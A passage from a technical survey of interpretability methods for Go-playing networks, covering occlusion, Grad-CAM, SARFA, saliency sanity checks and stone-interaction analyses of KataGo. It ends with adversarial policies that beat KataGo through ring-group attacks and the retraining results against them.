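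Half of the ladders in the data succeed, so always guessing "escape" would score about 50%. The convolutional network's result is therefore poor, although the scoring counted uncertain predictions as wrong. Its ten blocks have enough reach to cover the board, so this is further evidence that reach alone isn't enough for a network trained on human moves to read ladders. But the test measures only what a trained head can extract from the activations, not whether the network uses this information to choose moves. Du's patching tested that for channel 118.

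Ju and colleagues also show an attention map for a position with a ladder. The map, which shows how strongly one point draws on information from others, highlights three black stones and the distant stone they can connect to. The researchers take this as a sign that the network captures the ladder concept, but channel 118 is a reason for caution. Moving one attacking stone to remove the ladder would show whether the same stones remain highlighted.

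Repeating Du's experiment on KataGo would require an extra control because KataGo has ladder input planes, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits with solving its ladder problem. A breaker on the far side of the board changes these planes as well as the stone planes. Keeping the ladder planes the same for both boards in a pair would show whether the network has learned anything about breakers from the stones.

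## Which stones a move depends on: occlusion, Grad-CAM and gradient maps

Du used patching to find a channel that affects whether Leela Zero continues a ladder. A Go player would more naturally ask which stones affect a move. Pang and Ito (2018) studied this with methods from image recognition in *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*. They first visualised the intermediate layers of policy networks to diagnose what happens during training. These pictures can show, for example, a channel that is zero at every point of every position. Its ReLU then passes no gradient, so its filter has stopped learning.

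They then used occlusion, covering parts of the input board and measuring how the predicted move changed. The 2021 version of their study adds Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image classifiers, and combines its maps with the board to explain the network's choice of move.

### Occlusion

Let $F_m(x)$ be the network's output for move $m$ in position $x$, for example the move's probability. The effect of a region $R$ of the board is

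$$\Delta_m(R)=F_m(x)-F_m(x_{-R})$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the same position without the stones in $R$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original position and record $F_m(x)$.
2. Remove the stones in one region and encode the board again.
3. Run the new board and subtract its output from the original one.
4. Put the stones back and repeat with the next region.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.60. Removing stone A lowers it to 0.15, removing stone B lowers it to 0.58, and removing stone C raises it to 0.70. The differences are 0.45, 0.02 and −0.10, so A strongly supports the move, B hardly matters and C counts against it.

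Fleuret's example for photographs uses a mask of 32×32 pixels that moves two pixels at a time. In Go a single stone can decide the game, so masking one point at a time makes sense. A 3×3 mask can cover nine stones, and the map wouldn't show which of them mattered. Occlusion needs one forward pass for each location of the mask, which Fleuret describes as computationally intensive. On a Go board the researcher can skip the empty points, so a position with 150 stones takes 151 passes, including one for the unmasked position.

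In Leela Zero, step 2 includes the history planes, because a stone missing only from the current position looks as if the opponent has just captured it.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2017). It combines an activation map with a gradient, but the gradient stops at a convolutional layer inside the network, usually the last one, instead of continuing to the input. Write $A^k(q)$ for the value of channel $k$ at point $q$ in that layer, and $s_m$ for the score of the chosen move before the softmax. Grad-CAM computes

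$$\omega_k=\frac{1}{361}\sum_q\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial A^k(q)},\qquad L_m(q)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\omega_k\,A^k(q)\Big)$$

The weight $\omega_k$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the move's score. The map is the sum of all the channels with these weights, and the final ReLU removes the points where the sum is negative. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many stones are on the board.

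The channels of an image classifier's last layer are usually much coarser than the image, so the Grad-CAM map is blurry. Go networks keep the 19×19 grid throughout, so the map looks more precise, but a bright point in a deep layer may depend on stones far away, as the earlier activation maps showed.

The averaging causes a more serious problem in Go. In the previous account of Leela Zero's policy head, the score of a move at point $p$ was roughly $\alpha f_0(p_\downarrow)+\beta f_1(p)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are weighted sums of the last block's channels. The gradient for channel $k$ is therefore $\alpha v_{0k}$ at one point, $\beta v_{1k}$ at another and zero everywhere else. Averaging over the board gives

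$$\omega_k=\frac{\alpha v_{0k}+\beta v_{1k}}{361},\qquad L_m(q)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\alpha f_0(q)+\beta f_1(q)}{361}\Big)$$

The point $p$ has disappeared, so Grad-CAM draws the same map for every move on the board. That map resembles the policy itself, because $f_0$ and $f_1$ do. (The head's own ReLU can switch off either term, but this still allows only three different maps and a blank one.)

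An image classifier avoids this problem because its "cat" and "dog" outputs weight the channels differently. Moves in Go can share the same weights and differ only in location, which Grad-CAM discards when it averages the gradients. A policy head with unrelated weights for each move would also avoid the problem. For Leela Zero, a researcher could keep the location by multiplying each unit's gradient by its activation before summing the channels, or could apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer.

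### Explaining a probability

An inner unit has its own value, but a move's probability also depends on the scores of all the other moves. If $G_m$ is the input gradient of the score $s_m$ and $P_q$ is the probability of move $q$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln P_m}{\partial x}=G_m-\sum_q P_q\,G_q$$

Suppose only two moves are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Removing a stone raises the second score to 2 and leaves the first unchanged. The first move's probability falls to 50%, so an occlusion map marks the stone as supporting that move. This is reasonable as an explanation of why the network prefers the first move to the second, but misleading as an explanation of what makes the first move good.

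A map of the raw score has the opposite weakness. It highlights a stone that adds 3 to every move's score, even though that stone doesn't affect which move the network chooses.

Probabilities also hide effects when the network is confident. The derivative of $P_m$ with respect to the move's score is $P_m(1-P_m)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%, so a gradient map of $P_m$ is nearly blank for an almost certain move. The log-odds, $\ln\big(P_m/(1-P_m)\big)$, avoid this problem because they rise by 1 whenever the move's score rises by 1.

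Removing a stone for an occlusion test in Go also creates a new legal move at the vacated point. If the stone was important and belonged to the player to move, the best move may be to put it back. The original move's probability then falls even if its score stays the same. The researcher can avoid this by leaving the vacated point out of the softmax.

### Boards with missing stones

Removing stones from a legal Go position always leaves a legal one, because each remaining part of a broken chain has a liberty at a vacated point. But the result can be very unlike the training positions. For instance, removing a stone from the middle of a solid wall leaves a gap that one of the players would normally have filled long ago. The network's output may then be unreliable because the shape is unlike those in training.

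Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, argues that removing part of the input works better for games than for photographs. A game position without one piece is usually still valid, whereas deleting the pixels of a cat's head leaves a picture of a headless cat. This argument is stronger for chess, where players capture pieces one at a time, than for Go, where a capture removes a whole chain. In Go it therefore helps to also test moving the stone far away, which should have about the same effect as removing it if the move depends on the stone's presence.

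### Seven methods in Breakthrough

Pálsson and Björnsson compared occlusion with six other methods in *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022). They trained a network with five residual blocks on 630,000 self-play games of Breakthrough, using a 5×6 board. In Breakthrough, pieces move one square forward, straight or diagonally, but capture only diagonally, and a player wins by reaching the far row. The researchers gave the network only the current position, so that the explanations wouldn't have to account for earlier ones, and applied the methods to its estimate of who would win.

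Four of the methods use gradients or similar backward calculations: gradient times input, integrated gradients, GradientShap (which averages gradients at points between the position and sampled reference inputs) and DeepLIFT. The other three, occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling, use only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME removes random sets of pieces and fits a linear formula to the results. Shapley value sampling adds the pieces in many random orders and averages how much each one changes the output.

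In one example position, most of the methods highlighted the pieces an expert would pick out, namely White's main attacker, its supporting piece and Black's defenders. The plain gradient map was inconclusive.

To test the rankings, Pálsson and Björnsson generated 10,000 positions from self-play and played each one out with and without the piece that a method ranked highest for the player to move. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked piece. The table shows how often the player to move won.

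| Method | Even position, highest-ranked piece removed | Even position, lowest-ranked piece removed | Winning position, highest-ranked piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51% | 51% | 90% |
| Occlusion | 31% | 46% | 50% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% | 51% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| GradientShap | 36% | 54% | 57% |
| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% | 56% |
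| Gradient times input | 49% | 52% | 66% |

(The network's average estimate was 0.00 in the even positions and +0.90 in the winning ones.)

Removing the piece that gradient times input ranked highest made almost no difference in even positions. A player would want to know the effect of removing a whole piece, though gradients arguably aren't meant to predict that.

Occlusion has a built-in advantage here because it ranks pieces using the same operation as the test. It did much worse when the researchers removed pieces one after another, starting with the lowest-ranked. In that test, LIME and Shapley value sampling preserved a winning position longest, and occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse than the rest. Occlusion scores each piece with all the others still on the board, so its ranking can miss pieces that substitute for one another.

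A third test, which removed nothing, measured how important each method rated the piece that would reach the far row, in positions four moves before the win (counting both players' moves). LIME and Shapley value sampling gave this piece high values, while occlusion did worst. But a high value isn't necessarily correct, because if a second piece could also have won, the network's estimate may have depended very little on the first.

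The tests lack two useful comparisons, a randomly chosen piece and the piece furthest forward. The second matters because Pálsson and Björnsson found that a piece's row was the best predictor of its importance in all three methods they examined this way. Always picking the most advanced piece, without using the network, might therefore do well in every test. A good score would then show that the map fits Breakthrough, but not that it fits this network.

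### "Explain Your Move"

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, developed a scoring rule called SARFA, which uses removal but tries to isolate reasons for one particular move. It starts with $Q(s,a)$, the expected result of playing action $a$ in position $s$. A softmax over these values gives $P(s,a)$. If the agent chooses $\hat a$ and removing one piece changes $s$ into $s'$, the first quantity is

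$$\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

The second compares the remaining moves. Leave out $\hat a$, apply the softmax again to get $P_{\text{rem}}$, and compute

$$D=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big),\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score is low if either $\Delta p$ or $K$ is low. The rule counts only moves that are legal both before and after the removal, which in Go also excludes the point the removed stone occupied.

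In an invented example, an agent has three moves with values 2, 1 and 0, and it plays the first. The last two columns compare SARFA with an earlier measure from Iyer and colleagues, which is the drop in the chosen move's value.

| Removed piece | New values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA | Drop in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which supports the chosen move | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 2 |
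| B, which helps every move equally | 1, 0, −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| C, which prevents the second move | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 |

SARFA correctly ignores B, unlike the older measure. Puri and colleagues also want pieces like C to score low, because they affect only an alternative move, but in this example the rule barely reduces C's score. Even if the second move became vastly better, $K$ couldn't fall below 0.76, because that move already has most of the probability among the two remaining moves.

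If the rule is applied to Go with values from −1 to +1, a best move at +1 gets a softmax probability of only 3.6% when 199 other moves are at −1. The scores in that position would all be small, although their order could still be informative.

Puri and colleagues show one Go example, from the program MiniGo. Black tries to rescue three stones by starting to surround four white ones. SARFA highlights the white group and the black stones around it. A map based on the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) highlights almost every stone. Puri and colleagues also find that SARFA's maps are more focused in the video games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, where they blur parts of the screen instead of removing pieces. They support these comparisons with example pictures, not measurements.

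In a chess study, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 saw 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess engine.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The results for the last method need caution because the paper's text describes its maps as marginally better than no map, but in these figures they are far worse. The main result also has a simple alternative explanation, which is that the maps worked as hints. Stockfish had presumably found the solution, so showing people the pieces involved in its move would help them solve the puzzle whether or not the map reflected how the engine arrived at that move.

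Puri and colleagues also had three experts rated above 2200 mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and used the majority opinion as the standard. SARFA reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random piece that the experts, or SARFA, had rated unimportant. This is good evidence that SARFA's ratings match strong players' judgments of which pieces matter. However, a network could play the right move by relying on pieces that no expert would mark, and a faithful map would then score badly.

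Greydanus and colleagues had a different aim, which partly answers the criticism of their maps. They wanted to show what an agent responds to in general, including in its estimate of the outcome, so a map that highlights many things isn't necessarily wrong. They also trained agents to rely on hint pixels added to the screen, and their maps helped non-experts tell these agents from normal ones with similar scores. Unlike the puzzle studies, this experiment tests a map against something known about the agent.

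Puri and colleagues list some limitations of their method that matter more in Go than in chess. Removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty point, such as a liberty, so they suggest adding pieces as well. The method also scores each piece separately, so it ignores dependencies between pieces.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the weight-scrambling experiment that Bau describes, using image classifiers. They scrambled the weights in stages from the output towards the input, with 17 stages for the largest network, and compared each new map with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

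They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a normally trained network has learned about the labels should look different for a network trained on shuffled labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they still looked plausible when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

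Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients kept the outline of the object even after several stages of randomisation. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed fairly high for absolute values but fell to about zero almost immediately for signed values. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product, especially when much of the input is zero.

Most points in a Go position are empty, so two unrelated maps that are zero at every empty point can still correlate strongly. Suppose a position has 100 stones, and each map gives every stone a random value with a random sign. The expected rank correlation over all 361 points is zero if the signs are kept, but about 0.97 if only absolute values are compared, because both maps are zero at the same 261 points. A test of gradient times input or occlusion in Go should therefore compare only the occupied points.

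*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one of two replies that appeared in 2021, argues that the result depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contains more than one object, and different networks are trained to classify different objects. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this modified test, so it gave no reason to prefer either. Failing the original test may therefore reflect the choice of images as well as the method.

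*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to the weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random. But the paper cautions that the results depend on how the researcher randomises the weights.

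The modified test would be easy to adapt to Go. Two identical networks could learn from the same positions, one to predict who will own the upper left corner and the other the lower right. If the maps are right, each should highlight stones that affect its own corner. This would also control for the layout of the network, which gives nearby stones more influence even before training. In two stacked 3×3 convolutions, nine paths lead to the unit from the centre of its 5×5 receptive field, compared with one from each corner. A bright area around the chosen move is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to rely on the stones there.

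Researchers still use the randomisation test, but its result can depend on the similarity measure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists rank correlation alongside measures of visual structure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image transformer, and found low similarity between the maps from before and after its weights were randomised, though the Pearson correlation was higher than the rank correlation. Low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

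### Software for board games

For chess at least, researchers no longer have to write this code from scratch. The lczerolens tutorial, whose outputs date from September 2025, shows input gradients and then Grad-CAM maps for Maia-1900, a convolutional network that imitates human players. The user loads a network and a position, then chooses an output to explain. To explain the estimated result, the tutorial uses the network's win output and applies Grad-CAM to two layers, one with 64 channels inside the network and one with 32 in the value head.

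It also draws a Grad-CAM map for the highest-scoring move, using the last convolution in the policy head. If that layer outputs the move scores directly, the averaging problem from Leela Zero becomes worse. The chosen score depends on one channel at one square, so only that channel gets a nonzero weight. The map then shows the scores of other moves in the same channel rather than the pieces that support the chosen move.

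The top three moves in the example have scores of 10.60, 10.55 and 10.30. The softmax makes the first only about 4% more likely than the second and 34% more likely than the third. In such a position, mapping the difference between two scores, $s_1-s_2$, would be useful because it cancels everything that helps both moves equally. This also applies to Go, where several moves are often almost equally good. A researcher adapting the tool's approach to Go would mainly have to replace the chess encoding and draw the results on a 19×19 board.

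## Stones that matter only in combination

Occlusion gives each stone its own score, which is misleading when a pattern needs several stones at once. In the capture detector, removing the stone in atari or any of the three around it lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 4, but removing all four stones together lowers the value by only 1.

As in Breakthrough, occlusion can also miss stones that do the same job. Suppose a unit fires whenever a ladder is broken, and the board has two ladder breakers, A and B. If only one is removed, the other still breaks the ladder, so both stones score 0, even though the ladder would work if both were removed.

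### The effect of a set

One solution is to give scores to sets of stones as well. Write $v(T)$ for the output when only the stones in $T$ remain out of those under study. The interaction of a set $S$ is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of stones in $S$. This equals $v(S)$ minus the interactions of all the smaller sets inside $S$, so it measures what the stones do together beyond what their subsets do. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, take the formula from a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi on bargaining games.

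The table applies it to two invented stones that strengthen each other and to the two ladder breakers.

| Stones on the board | Strengthening stones: $v$ | $I$ | Ladder breakers: $v$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the first case, A and B contribute 1 and 2 separately and another 2 together. In the second, the interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same effect twice. In each column, the interactions add up to the output with both stones present. For the capture detector, the set of all four stones has an interaction of 1 and every smaller set has 0, which means the unit responds only when all four stones are present.

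A researcher who still wants one number per stone can divide each interaction equally among its members. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that this gives the Shapley value, which the Breakthrough study estimated from random orders:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Each stone of the capture detector gets ¼, because the unit switches on when the last of the four stones is added, and each stone is last in a quarter of the orders. Each ladder breaker gets 1 − ½ = ½. The capture detector's equal shares match a player's view that the capture needs all four stones. Unlike DeepLIFT's shares, they don't show that the filter weights the centre more heavily.

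### Which stones support a new move

In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) asked which other stones help a newly added stone change the network's estimate of the winner. This is a narrower question that doesn't require testing every subset. They studied the value network of ELF OpenGo, which has 20 residual blocks and follows the AlphaGo Zero design.

They first looked for the part of the board that matters. They trained "student" networks to reproduce the value network's output from a limited region, either one of four overlapping 13×13 corners or one of nine overlapping 10×10 squares. Another network learned how much weight to give each region in a position, so that

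$$\Delta\hat y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta y_i$$

where $\Delta\hat y$ is the change in the value network's output when the new stone appears, $\Delta y_i$ is the change in student $i$'s output, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight. Of each size, they kept the region with the largest $|\alpha_i\Delta y_i|$.

The second step looks inside the networks for units that the new stone affects. If $o$ and $o'$ are a unit's values before the ReLU with and without the new stone, and $C$ is the unit's share of the output, the method computes

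$$\tilde C=C\,\frac{|o-o'|}{o},\qquad \tilde C_j=\tilde C\,\frac{x_jw_j}{o+\max(-b,0)}$$

for $o>0$, where $x_j$ is an input to the unit, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ the bias. The second formula passes the unit's share back to its inputs, layer by layer, until it reaches the stones.

Suppose the new stone is the third own neighbour in the capture detector, and the detector is the whole network. The sum before the ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio in the first formula is 1. The stone in atari gets 3/(1 + 5) = ½, and each of the two older neighbours gets 1/6. The map correctly links the new stone to all three, most strongly to the stone it threatens.

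A unit that the new stone switches off gets a share of zero. So when a move destroys an eye, a unit that detects the eye adds nothing to the map, even if destroying the eye was the purpose of the move. Other units may make up for this. One published map highlights a white stone that, according to the players who interpreted it, has less room to make eyes after Black's move.

A student also can't link two points that don't both fit in its region. In xela's broken ladder, for example, White starts at G4 and the breaker is at Q16, and no 13×13 corner contains both. Ling and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding the full value network's map to those of the two chosen students.

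### How Ling and colleagues judged the maps

Players with a four-dan grade labelled how strongly each existing stone worked with or against the new one. The maps had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.3633 with these labels. For two maps that each sum to 1, the usual version of this measure is

$$J=\frac{\sum_v\min(p_v,q_v)}{\sum_v\max(p_v,q_v)}$$

where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the two values for stone $v$. If Ling and colleagues used this version, about 53% of the weight in the two maps overlapped. That number is hard to interpret without a simple comparison, such as a map that gives more weight to stones near the new move. Since most of the stones that matter to a move are close to it, such a map might do well too.

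The players also gave the maps an average rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("perfect"). They suggested reasons for individual results, for example that a black stone scored highly because it worked with the new one to split White's stones into two groups. These reasons are plausible, but the players gave them after seeing the results. The method is also difficult to contradict, because Ling and colleagues can explain either sign. A white stone with a positive score for Black, for instance, may just be inefficiently placed. The researchers therefore compared only the absolute strengths, so their test doesn't show whether the signs are right.

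### Ten stones in KataGo

Zhou and colleagues calculated the interactions between stones for KataGo's value network. They generated positions by letting KataGo play itself and chose five white and five black stones in each. The other stones stayed on the board throughout. Keeping or removing each of the ten chosen stones gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 boards, and the output for each board was the log-odds of White winning.

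Zhou and colleagues used two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only when all its stones are present, while an OR interaction takes effect when at least one is. Describing the two ladder breakers takes three AND interactions, with effects of 1, 1 and −1, but only one OR interaction, with an effect of 1. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "present" and "absent" exchanged and the sign reversed. The same outputs therefore have many descriptions. Zhou and colleagues searched for the description with the smallest total absolute effect, which favours short lists of patterns.

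At first, most of the important interactions involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to removing unequal numbers of white and black stones. As White's surplus grows, the log-odds level off, and the interaction formula turns this curve into apparent patterns. Suppose the output depends only on the number of white stones and is 0, 1, 2 and 2 for zero to three stones. Then the set of three has an interaction of 2 − 3×2 + 3×1 − 0 = −1.

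If the full position is balanced, 352 of the 1,024 boards in this experiment have at least two more stones of one colour than of the other. The researchers therefore subtracted a learned correction for each colour difference, and proposed an additional penalty on interactions of six or more stones. With the revised method, more than 90% of the interactions had small effects across 50 positions. The resulting patterns are simpler, but they now describe the network's output relative to a typical board with the same colour difference.

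### How closely the patterns reproduce the output

Zhou and colleagues kept interactions at least 15% as strong as the strongest one, usually about 100 to 250 per position. Ten stones give 2,046 possible interactions, counting AND and OR separately, so they kept roughly 5–12%.

Their graph shows a close match to the network's output on all 1,024 boards. But the formula behind it adds up every interaction, including the small ones they discarded. Apart from the corrections, this full sum matches the network's output by construction, whether or not the network uses a few simple patterns. The graph therefore doesn't show how closely the 100 to 250 patterns alone match the output.

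Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, report the missing kind of test for networks that process images, text and 3D point clouds. The 100 strongest interactions, plus a constant, reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of the inputs with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The inputs had nine or ten parts, so there were roughly five to ten outputs per interaction. This is good evidence that a short list of interactions can reproduce a network's outputs, but it doesn't show that this holds for Go networks.

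The theory behind the short lists may not apply to Go either. One of Zhang and colleagues' two conditions is that the average output rises as more of the input becomes visible. That makes sense for an image classifier's confidence in the right answer, but there is no obvious reason for White's winning chances to rise as stones of both colours return to the board. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), an earlier study, derives a limit on the number of strong interactions by assuming that the outputs on masked inputs are relatively stable, but in Go the loss of one stone can reverse the result. Zhou and colleagues recognised that the conditions were hard to verify for a value network, so they measured the interactions directly.

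Small errors in the output are another problem. The interaction of $m$ stones combines $2^m$ outputs, so independent errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ produce an error of

$$2^{m/2}\sigma$$

For ten stones this is 32 times the original error. Zhou and colleagues let their method adjust each output by up to 0.38 in log-odds, enough to turn an even game into a 59% chance of winning. The limit was one hundredth of the average strength of the top 1% of uncorrected interactions, which must therefore have averaged about 38. A change of only 6.9 takes an even game to a 99.9% chance of winning, so very large effects of opposite sign were cancelling each other out. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies interactions to language models, still includes a step for removing small errors.

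### Coalitions and Go players

A list of 100 patterns is too long to teach anyone, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that appear in several of them, which they call coalitions. The patterns {1, 3, 8}, {1, 3, 8, 9} and {1, 3, 4, 5, 8}, for example, share the coalition {1, 3, 8}. Its score is

$$\varphi(T)=\sum_{S\supseteq T}\frac{|T|}{|S|}\,I(S)$$

where $I(S)$ now includes both AND and OR interactions. If the three patterns had effects of 0.5, −0.4 and 1, the coalition would score 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.8 in White's favour.

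Professional players helped choose 50 coalitions and compared the scores with their own understanding. In one game, adding white stone 1 to a coalition lowered its score, and the players agreed that the stone was a low-value move. Other scores confused them. For example, the coalition {1, 2, 3, 4} scored +1.34, while {1, 2, 3, 9} scored −1.71. The players also co-wrote the study, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

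Comparing a coalition with and without a stone is also a poor way to judge that stone. Suppose {2, 3, 8} has an interaction of 1, stone 1 has an effect of 5 on its own, and all other interactions are zero. The coalition {2, 3, 8} scores 1. Adding stone 1 lowers the score to 0, because no interaction contains all four stones, so stone 1 looks worthless despite its large effect. In one of the study's other games, the players valued a stone that this kind of comparison had marked as low-value.

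Zheng and colleagues tested their coalition measures on small networks trained to reproduce 20 formulas with known interactions. One measure is the share of a coalition's interaction strength that comes from patterns containing all its members. It averaged 0.948 for groups that always acted together in the formulas, 0.590 for groups that sometimes did and 0.013 for groups that never did. This share doesn't show whether a coalition is complete. In the capture detector, the centre stone and one neighbour score 1, the maximum, although those two stones alone never activate the unit.

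For the 2025 version of their study, Zheng and colleagues hired five expert players to examine coalitions from KataGo. The researchers excluded coalitions of more than six stones, which often had little effect and probably reflected noise. Some of the remaining coalitions didn't fit the players' intuition. The researchers suggest that the network has learned long-term regularities that humans miss, and the players said they had learned something new. But the odd coalitions could also come from the way coalitions are calculated. One way to tell would be to give players new positions and check whether the coalitions help them predict KataGo's estimates.

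### What counts as an absent stone

All these calculations need a replacement for an absent stone. The Go studies leave the point empty. Zhang and colleagues replace parts of an image or text with fixed vectors and move the missing part of a point cloud to the centre of the object.

The choice of what replaces a removed stone can change which stones seem to matter. The eye filter from the first section gives 1 for an empty point with own stones on all four sides, and subtracts ½ for each opposing stone on a diagonal. Suppose two diagonals also hold own stones. If removing a stone leaves an empty point, these diagonal stones have no effect, since the filter gives 1 with or without them. If an opposing stone replaces each removed stone, the filter gives 0 without the two diagonal stones, ½ with only one and 1 with both, so each has an effect of ½.

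Both answers are correct, because the first compares a stone with an empty point and the second compares it with an opposing stone. A Go player would probably find the second more useful here, because the diagonal stones protect the eye by keeping the opponent out. But swapping colours, unlike removing stones, can leave a chain without liberties. It makes sense to calculate the interactions both ways and trust a pattern more if it appears in both.

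### The cost of checking every subset

The full calculation takes little compute for a single unit in the first layer, because its receptive field has nine points and therefore at most 512 subsets. Ten stones anywhere on the board need 1,024 evaluations, and 20 need about a million. A position with 150 stones has about $1.4\times10^{45}$ subsets, so a researcher studying anything that depends on the whole board has to choose a few stones.

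The choice of fixed background affects the patterns. If the background includes the stone in atari and one of its neighbours, the capture detector's four-stone pattern shrinks to two stones. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that two stones are enough to activate the detector.

For larger positions, a cheaper option is to remove stones in pairs from the full board $N$:

$$D(i,j)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

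With 150 stones, this takes 11,326 evaluations, including the full board and the boards with one stone missing. Every pair in the capture detector gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the two ladder breakers give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The sign therefore shows whether both stones are required or either one is enough. The test would still miss three interchangeable breakers, because removing any two leaves the third.

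## What the choice of positions hides: large encircling groups

A list of top-activating positions can't show how a unit responds to kinds of positions that are missing from the collection the researcher searched. This matters in Go because strong networks have a serious weakness in positions that ordinary games almost never contain. They misjudge a large group that forms a closed ring around other stones.

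### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat one fixed KataGo network. The adversary's search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's stones, which by now form a ring, and captures them. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that even a fairly new player might find. It typically puts its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

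The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting the researchers consider superhuman. When KataGo used 10 million steps, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary is otherwise a weak player, ranked around 17 kyu (novice level) on a public Go server.

Without further training, the adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates probably understate the two programs' weakness, because the adversary predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 steps per move. Wu also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on test positions, and all three badly misjudged the ring groups.

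### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using positions with ring groups to start 0.08% of its self-play games, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won against KataGo's policy head alone, and it won none of 400 games when KataGo used search. But after further training against the new network, the adversary started winning again.

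*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated this against later KataGo networks and tested two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and the adversary took turns to improve. The second replaced the convolutions with a vision transformer, trained only on its own self-play games. The table combines these results with those of the first study and of *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. In all but the first two rows, the adversary had extra training against the network listed or an earlier version of it.

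| Network | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

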